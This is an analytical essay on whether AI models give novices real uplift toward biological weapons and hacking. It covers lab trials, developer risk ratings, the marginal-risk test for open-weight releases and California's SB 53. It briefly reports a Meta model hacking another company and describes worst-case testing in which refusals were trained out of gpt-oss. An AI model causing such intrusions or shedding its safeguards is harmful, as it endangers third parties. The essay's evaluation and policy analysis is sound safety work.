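The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. Participants had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

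Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

People with models did better on other measures. With a model, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and more of the people with models completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes this as a positive trend that isn't statistically significant.

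So few people finished that the main comparison had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rate they observed without models, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. OpenAI's 2024 study had a similar problem, though Hong and colleagues explain theirs much more prominently.

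The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that access helps at least somewhat at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But it is the better guide to the likely size of the effect, because it uses far more of the data than the nine successes behind the main result.

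The result surprised both experts and skilled forecasters, which makes it more informative than most null results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records. Their median prediction was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who replied to a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

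### How both results can be true

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Questions and design problems on a computer | Physical tasks in a laboratory |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Completing three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Internet and models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Ratio of rates 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
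| Later pooled estimate | None | 1.42 per typical task (0.74–2.62) |

The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, since both groups of researchers used systems from roughly the same few months, including several of the same ones. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the laboratory group had the less restricted versions.

Statistical noise explains part of the gap. Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit, and their interval allows a true success rate with models as high as 17%. But the intervals for both of their estimates have an upper limit of 2.62, well below the gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, advise against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study. An exact comparison would be a mistake, but a real difference between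 the settings still seems much more likely than a coincidence.

The difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work explains most of this. A good model can often supply the information needed to answer a question, but someone completing a sequence of laboratory tasks also has to keep cells free of contamination, notice when they look unhealthy and do dozens of small things correctly. A failure at any point ruins the result, so a model that helps a lot with one task may barely change how many people finish. Models helped most clearly with growing cells, but most people who managed that failed at a later task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video shows how to do something with one's hands.

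Zhang and colleagues found no gain on one task, which hints in the same direction. The task was a long virology problem, and every participant received the published paper that described the method. Novices without models scored 58%, and novices with models scored 53%. The researchers suspect that models help mainly by finding and selecting the right information, which the paper had already provided. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this is weak evidence.

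Chan and colleagues also conclude in their review that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. In their 2024 trials, RAND, OpenAI and Meta all asked people for written plans or answers, which is digital work. They found no significant gain, but later researchers found a large one in the same kind of work.

### Was laboratory skill really the obstacle?

People could read the Hong result as proof that books and chatbots cannot replace hands-on experience, in which case better models would change little. But they could also read it as proof that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, and better models could then change a lot.

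Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with RAND researchers to find out from the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a step in the DNA task that requires no manual skill, in which participants had to work out which pieces of DNA would fit together and by what method. Of the 60 participants with models who reached this step, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 as requesting the right materials. Only 12 then completed the task, so the bench work looked like the obstacle.

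But many of the 56 had requested several options, some right and some wrong. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the right ones with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the bench work alone may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

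Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had often given wrong advice at this step, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This makes the skill explanation less convincing, but it doesn't measure uplift. The people who worked out the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory, which would make 41% too high for everyone else. Nobody yet knows whether novices would do better with a 2026 model, because the researchers tested the advice without putting new people in a laboratory.

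Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial provides some support for this, even without AI. Five people with almost no experience completed the core sequence in eight weeks using only the internet, and 55% of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, far more than the researchers had expected. Hands-on work was a serious obstacle, but many beginners got past parts of it.

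The trial may also make the work look easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, but also against inferring that a novice could set up a laboratory and complete such a project alone.

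### What the developers decided about their own models

While researchers were still running these trials, developers began to classify their models as more dangerous. Anthropic was the first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections against CBRN misuse. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said the company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring those protections, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials with novices had found notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. If Anthropic's trials were that small, its evidence of uplift had much the same weakness as the reassuring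 evidence from 2024.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which its safety framework requires extra safeguards before release. It said in the system card that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Less than a year earlier, it had cited the need for laboratory skill as a reason to think o1 could not give such help.

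In 2024, developers treated a failure to find significant uplift as a reason to say the risk was low. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out significant uplift, though neither claimed to have proved that its model was dangerous. Acting on an inconclusive result is sensible for a danger this severe, but it means the new ratings don't show that the old ones were wrong.

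By 2026, Anthropic's safety framework had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, roughly the danger that had led it to add protections to Opus 4, and the other covers novel weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. A model below a developer's threshold can therefore still help capable people a good deal. The finding also concerns a different group from the beginners Hong and colleagues studied.

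In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On September 1 it went beyond precaution and announced that Astra was its first model at that level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* describes how the company prepared for the release. This doesn't show that Meta's 2024 hacking study was wrong about Llama 3, because Astra is a different company's model and OpenAI's classification is not a trial comparing people with and without AI.

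| When | Model | Developer's decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Stricter CBRN safeguards | Precaution; threshold not confirmed |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | "High" for biology and chemistry | Precaution; no definitive evidence |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Below the threshold for novel weapons | Judgement, with significant help to well-resourced actors |
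| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "Critical" for cybersecurity | Designation, after an earlier "cannot rule out" |

### Were the assurances wrong?

Nobody has refuted the 2024 results for the models that RAND, OpenAI and Meta tested. Refuting them would take a much larger trial with the same models, and there is little reason to run one now. The chatbots of 2023 probably gave beginners little practical help. The measurements were too imprecise to support the strongest claims people based on them, though they were not wrong.

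Peppin and colleagues' claim about "current models" went out of date sooner. By the time they wrote it, AISI had seen models match its experts on some biology questions. Zhang and colleagues were collecting data when Opus 4 came out in May 2025, 16 months after RAND and OpenAI published. Their tasks were different from writing an attack plan, so they did not repeat the earlier trials, but they did test the general claim that a chatbot gives a novice little beyond what an internet search does. By then, that claim was clearly false for biology questions.

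Later evidence best supports OpenAI's argument about o1, that non-experts lack the laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues gave novices stronger models than o1, with fewer restrictions and a laboratory to work in, and still found no improvement in how many people finished. Predictions in 2024 that hands-on work would limit novices for a while were right, and most of the experts Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected models to help more than they did. This evidence does not show that experts gain little, since no published trial of this size has tested experts in a laboratory.

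On balance, the 2024 assurances were plausible about the models tested, though weakly supported even then, and they remained correct about novices in the laboratory for at least a year and a half. They were also unusually easy to overstate. Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the time of writing and called for continual reassessment, but anyone who later quoted it without a date dropped that limit.

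### How long does a no-uplift finding last?

A result about one model, one group of users and one task doesn't expire, but it becomes outdated as evidence about the models available when someone cites it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an essay on the Hong trial by one of the people who ran it. He calls the result a "mid-2025 snapshot" and points out that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The trial began in late June 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, so the result was already nearly eight months behind current models when it was published. Preparing the trial had taken four people more than a year.

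METR proposes running trials like this about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million, which is little by industry standards and within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost. METR sees the shortage of people who can organise such trials as a bigger problem than the cost. Even with two trials a year, if each took as long to publish as this one, the latest published result would often be over six months old, though METR expects later trials to go faster.

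Testing still falls short of this advice. In November 2026, the developers of Beam described a small trial in which novices wrote plans that were not tested in a laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the trial does not measure laboratory skill or troubleshooting, and mentions early-stage laboratory trials for more capable models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, explains that researchers cannot easily test the whole path to an attack and so rely on "snapshots" of parts of it.

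How long a null result holds depends on why novices failed. It might last for years if nobody can learn careful bench work from text, but only until the next model if they failed because a model recommended the wrong materials. Parry and colleagues' forecasters seem to have leaned toward the first explanation. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis gives reasons to expect faster change, but only a repeat of the trial can settle the question. Developers could make null results much more useful by explaining why people failed. None of the 2024 studies did so in enough detail for a reader to judge how long the reassurance would last.

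A closed model that offered no uplift at release could offer some a year later, even if the model has not changed, because users and tools also change. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of their participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice, which many people may soon do out of habit. They also note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing DNA and writing instructions.

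METR accepts some risk between trials, because a developer that sells access to a model can tighten its safeguards if the next trial goes badly. METR says this reasoning fails for irreversible releases.

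## Why do open-weight releases keep passing the marginal-risk test?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each compared a new model with open-weight models that people could already download, found it similar or slightly better, and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. Open-weight releases keep passing this test mainly because each model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

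The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues allows a new model to be compared with models already released, whereas the 2024 trials tested whether a chatbot was more useful than the internet. A developer can now say that its model adds no material risk even if the model is far more helpful than a search engine, as long as someone else has already released an equally helpful one.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

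OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff tried to estimate how much harm someone could do by modifying the model. They pointed out that developers of earlier open models, including Llama 3, had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would try to remove those refusals. OpenAI therefore made versions that did not refuse and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It did not release these versions.

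Wallace and colleagues compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on every hacking test and on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On the remaining biology test, it scored one point higher. In separate tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

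OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered but did not substantially advance the frontier. It said this finding contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This was better evidence than Meta had offered for Llama 3 a year earlier. OpenAI tested the kind of model an attacker would actually use. It did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Because a model that matches its open rivals could still be dangerous, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3 to try to show that gpt-oss was below the company's own danger threshold.

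That line was OpenAI's judgement, though. Zhang and colleagues included o3 among the systems that roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering hard biology questions correctly. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in the laboratory with models of about the same age, which makes OpenAI's judgement easier to defend. But the gpt-oss study used people only to provide expert scores for comparison, so it measured what the model could do, not how much it helped anyone.

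Wallace and colleagues also described the main weakness of the marginal-risk test they were using. A series of open releases could push the frontier to "high or critical levels" without any single release adding much risk, so they urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. They thought even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Inkling and Beam

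Thinking Machines, an American AI company, applied a similar test to its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, outside testing by four organisations, and tests of versions trained to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open models. It said that finding a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", and that it had also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

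Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds open models and is backed by Nvidia and Sequoia, went further in relying on the comparison. Its *Frontier Open Intelligence* argues that the answer to AI safety is open science, not "security through obscurity". Reflection assessed Beam, its first open-weight model, under its own Open Safety Framework and rated it "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and hacking. A "Limited" rating means that a model does not materially help attackers or widen the threat *relative to comparable open-weight models*.

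To judge how much Beam could help someone make biological weapons, Reflection ran a trial with 20 people who had no science background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus using only the assigned model, and an expert scored the plan.

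The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but the typical participant in each group scored zero, as did nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1. *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the result is not statistically significant, and describes it as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam "in the tested setting".

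Reflection also concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot show this, because everyone in it had a model. A group of ten is also too small to reveal much about rare successes, which matter because an attack needs only one capable attacker. If one in four novices could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 6% of the time. The person who scored 56 may have been unusually able, or Kimi K3 may have been unusually helpful. A group without a model would have helped to separate these explanations.

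Oddly, using Kimi K3 as the baseline also means that the more it helps novices, the safer Beam looks. If Kimi K3 had given every participant a workable plan and Beam had given one to half of them, Beam would have passed easily.

Reflection used the trial as one input among several, and its other evidence fits the word "immaterial" better. It ran six tests of biological knowledge and skill on Beam and 12 other open models. Beam came eighth in two, eleventh in two and joint third in one. In the sixth, on practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, it had the highest score, at 61%. Its lead over the next model, which scored 60.7%, was immaterial, as Reflection says. But all 13 models beat the reference score for human experts, which was 31%, so the level the whole group had reached was material.

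Reflection's account of its biology tests also doesn't mention removing Beam's refusals first. This matters more for the trial with novices, because Beam may have refused requests that an attacker could have trained it to answer. It matters less for a test of knowledge that Beam would share anyway.

The comparisons behind the three releases were as follows:

| Model | Open models it was compared with | Tests of a version without refusals | Developer's conclusion on biology |
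|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking | Yes | Perhaps a small addition; no substantial advance |
| Inkling (2026) | Existing open-weight models | Yes | No new uplift over existing open models |
| Beam (2026) | 12 models, including gpt-oss and Inkling | None described | Immaterial contribution |

### How small steps add up

Reflection's baseline for Beam included none of the three open models that OpenAI used as a baseline in 2025. Newer models replaced them, including gpt-oss and Inkling, which had themselves passed the marginal-risk test.

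Suppose that each new leading open model is 5% more capable than the last, and that each developer reasonably calls a 5% gain immaterial. If *g* is the gain per release and *n* the number of releases, the total gain is

$$(1+g)^n - 1$$

If each release raises risk by 5% over the previous one, ten releases raise it by 1.05¹⁰ − 1, or about 63%, and 20 releases raise it by 165%. All ten developers would have described their own models accurately, but nobody would have had to decide whether a 63% increase was acceptable.

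A fixed baseline would give a different result for the same models. If the developers had agreed to stop at 20% above the best open model on a particular date, the first three releases would have passed, at a cumulative 5%, 10% and 16%, and the fourth would have failed at 22%.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests had confidence intervals several percentage points wide. A 5% gain on a score of 50% is only 2.5 points, so a developer could honestly report that each new model was "within noise" of the last. The small trials of 2024 had a similar problem, but here the undetected differences accumulate from one release to the next.

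The 5% figure is only an illustration, and real releases are less regular. Many open models are weaker than the current leader and so don't raise the baseline at all. Test scores also don't translate directly into risk. If novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, much better written advice might change little, at least for a time. But that is an argument about absolute risk, and a developer has to make it separately, because a comparison with the latest rival doesn't measure absolute risk.

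Developers could avoid the problem by comparing every new model with an old baseline as well as a recent one, for instance the best open model of 2024 and the best of last month. They could also set a fixed limit, like the "red line" in Tse and colleagues' framework. But it is hard to decide where to put the line, which is why a comparison with existing models is so attractive.

### What safety frameworks allow when a rival goes first

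Some frameworks let a developer do less if a competitor has already released a comparable model, though their preconditions differ.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the plainest clause of this kind, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

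Reflection's framework needs no exception because its definition of risk already includes a comparison with rivals. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model is rated "Critical" for hacking only if it makes a decisive contribution to a severe attack, or to a broad loss of security, that attackers could not already get from a published open model or a poorly safeguarded frontier model. Read literally, a model that could help cripple a power grid would not be Critical if a rival's open model could already do the same. A closed model with weak safeguards would have the same effect, so the least careful company could lower the rating of everyone else's models without any of those models changing.

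One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), published on METR's site, has a narrower clause on the theft of weights. It protects unreleased weights only if the model is "not inferior" to at least one open-weight model on the market. The wording is awkward, but the apparent purpose is to stop protecting a model once a better one is free to download. This clause is much easier to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download, and the developer still controls whether to release its own model.

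Such clauses could also be worded the opposite way. SB 1047 left all covered models out of its baseline, so the baseline would not have risen as the biggest developers released new ones.

### When is "it is already public" a good reply?

Supporters of open release answer that if a dangerous ability is already public, withholding one more model protects no one. An attacker who can't get Beam will download Kimi K3, so withholding Beam hurts only researchers, small companies and others with legitimate uses. On this view the 63% is real but irrelevant to any single release decision, because a developer can only choose whether to release its own model.

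The reply is right for a model that is no better than an existing open one and no cheaper or easier to misuse. Each release decision then mainly affects when the public gets an ability, because holding a model back delays access only until somebody else releases an equivalent. The delay is zero if an equivalent is already available, and about a month if the model is a month ahead of other open models.

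The delay can be longer if a company releases a model as good as the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives an estimate for hacking. The institute compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed models and looked for pairs that performed about equally:

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
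| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network simulations as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. It also says it probably slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get their best performance.

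AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. An open model as capable as the best closed ones would end that period at once. The reply that the ability is "already public" would be wrong, because people could previously use it only through a company that could monitor them, block them or withdraw the model.

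Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. It later tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not block work on attacks. A developer releasing another model like GLM-5.2 could therefore fairly say that the ability was already available, but a developer releasing the weights of something like Mythos Preview could not.

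Comparisons with closed models need particular care. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. That is a reasonable upper limit on what the attacker could do, but it treats a monitored service as though it were freely available. OpenAI's comparison with open models is the better test of whether an ability is already public.

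The reply can also fail because of cost, since one model may be cheaper to use on a large scale than another that is equally capable. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. DeepSeek's model was the weaker of the two open ones, so a test based only on capability would find that it added nothing. But someone with a fixed budget could run nearly 40 times as many attempts with it as with GLM-5.2. A developer that asked Thinking Machines' question, whether a model makes harmful abilities easier to use, would catch this if it took price into account.

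AISI's figures cover only hacking, and AISI says they should not be used to infer anything about other abilities. The gap for biology might be longer or shorter. Preparation time also helps less in biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software fix, which a company can send out within days.

The reply also assumes that a developer must either publish the weights or withhold the model. Thinking Machines suggests moving in stages, from limited access for defenders, to monitored public access, to services that let customers adapt a model they cannot download, and then to open weights if the evidence supports it. It sells a customization service of this kind, so the proposal also suits its business. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and not on precedent, which is what developers rely on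 when they argue that others have already released something similar.

The reply is weaker as an argument about regulation than as an argument about one company's choice. A single developer can't keep an ability out of circulation if its competitors are releasing it, but a rule that applied to all of them might. But GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies, which an American or British rule on releases would not directly bind, so a national rule would mostly delay models that were ahead of the Chinese ones. The benefit of that delay depends on the size of the gap, which is narrowing.

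### Meta's argument in August 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models designed to run on a laptop, on August 10, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta trained them from its larger closed model, Muse Spark, and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. The marginal-risk test will be harder for Muse Spark 1.2 to pass, since a small laptop model like Muse Glimmer is unlikely to be ahead of the open models already available.

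On the same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's long essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He asked Washington to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete", including disadvantages in access to training data, and opposed restricting access to foreign open models. He also wanted developers and the government to collaborate closely in place of "a rigid process and review timeline", as quoted by TechCentral.ie. President Trump had ordered a voluntary review process for advanced models in June, and his administration had missed its own August 1 deadline to announce the details.

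In return, Zuckerberg proposed that frontier developers give the government partly trained versions of new models, help it secure critical infrastructure, and work with the police to identify people who misuse AI. Early access would let officials start looking for weaknesses sooner. But he presented these steps as a way to speed up safe deployment without delaying public access, and he did not propose letting the government stop a release.

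In his 2024 letter he had said that one should ask whether a model makes more harm possible than a quick web search. His new security case for openness did not rest on a no-uplift finding, but on the argument that AI beyond human ability would be safe if everyone had it, because defenders would use it too and would have more computing power than attackers. One person with a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, he reasoned, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure. He cited the record of open-source software and the recent example of Hugging Face, which had used open models to repair its systems after an attack.

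That is evidence that defenders benefit from open models, and a fair objection to counting only attackers' gains, but it doesn't show that defenders benefit more. Many organisations are slow to update their systems, and Thinking Machines, which also favours openness, warns that attackers could exploit large numbers of unpatched systems before they are fixed. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg noted that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely done so. That record is reassuring about how often people try, but it dates from before they had the tools he was proposing to give everyone.

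Meta published its safety findings separately. The model card in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the chemical and biological risk no higher than "Moderate", and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes the tests behind the decision to launch the larger model, including comparisons with similar models. These are classifications under Meta's own framework, the same kind of assurance that other developers give. A rating of Muse Spark as a closed product would not settle whether to publish the weights of a later version, because Meta can monitor and restrict a closed product but not copies of the weights.

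Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. The incident makes it harder to ask for a lighter review of such models without saying what their tests found, though it doesn't refute an argument about who should have powerful AI.

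## What happened to the argument when developers reported higher risk?

By mid-2025, supporters of regulation were citing developers' findings too. A working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 relied partly on companies' reports that their models were becoming more dangerous. California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which includes a form of marginal-risk test. In September 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked Congress for mandatory rules.

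### Company reports as evidence for rules

Newsom's veto message asked for regulation informed by an analysis of how AI abilities were changing. He assigned the analysis to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented the group's findings in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

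They had published a draft in March. In the final version they wrote that evidence of models adding to CBRN risks from novices had grown even since then, and that companies' "own reporting" showed worrying jumps in capability. They cited these documents:

| Developer and date (2025) | What the developer reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | "Medium" risk for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy |
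| Anthropic, February (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | "Substantial probability" that its next model might need stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI, April (o3 and o4-mini) | Models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, May (Claude Opus 4) | Stricter safeguards added because the company could not rule out the need |

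Three of these are forecasts about future models, one is a rating and one is a precaution. The working group cited them without giving a figure for how much better people did with a model than without it. Some such evidence existed, since Anthropic's trials had found notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons before it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. "Medium" was also below the level at which OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards before release, so an opponent of regulation could have cited the same rating as reassurance.

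Bommasani and colleagues added that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. That test measured knowledge, and Hong and colleagues later found no clear gain when novices used models released at about the same time for laboratory work. The findings the group cited therefore showed that models had more knowledge and that developers were less confident that the models were safe, but not that a novice could now make a weapon.

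Even so, a company's warning about its own product usually deserves more weight than its reassurance, because a warning can reduce sales or lead to regulation. The difference is probably smaller in AI than in most industries, since a warning that a model outperforms expert virologists also advertises its abilities.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, had helped develop the marginal-risk framework and had contributed to the December 2024 review that found little support for fears about AI and biological weapons. The evidence had since changed, but he kept the framework. The California report recommends that policymakers "center their calculus around the *marginal risk*" and ask whether models pose dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

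The working group also argued that regulators do not need proof of harm. In 2024 Representative Lofgren had objected that there was little evidence of AI causing mass casualties. Bommasani and colleagues answered this sort of objection by noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great harm. They wanted policymakers to use modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past industries as well as records of actual harm. They listed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing, and noted that experts disagreed about whether such risks were months or decades away.

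They recommended making companies produce more evidence, through public disclosure, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. One of their historical examples was the tobacco industry, whose suppression of independent research had weakened efforts to protect consumers. They said they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives, but they wanted a way to check companies' claims, an approach they called "trust but verify".

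### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Senator Scott Wiener based his new bill on the working group's recommendations. In a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, his office quoted the passage on companies' own reporting as a reason to pass the bill. In 2024 Wiener had relied on a 2023 system card and on testimony that barely covered newer models. Now he could cite more recent warnings, collected by experts the governor had chosen.

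The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final bill on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after his veto of SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, includes the legislature's finding that advances in AI capabilities could pose catastrophic risks. The two bills compare as follows:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
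|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content, publishes it and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | Release prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
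| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers and CalCompute | Included | Included |

SB 53 therefore leaves the decision to release a model almost entirely to the developer, but it gives some legal force to developers' promises. A large developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it can face a penalty. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI cited its voluntary commitments as a reason not to pass a law.

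SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which addresses one of Anthropic's main concerns from 2024. The ban would cover a company that hid a bad result, but probably not one that reported "no significant uplift" from a very small trial. The law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and most researchers would accept the phrase as a literal description of the result.

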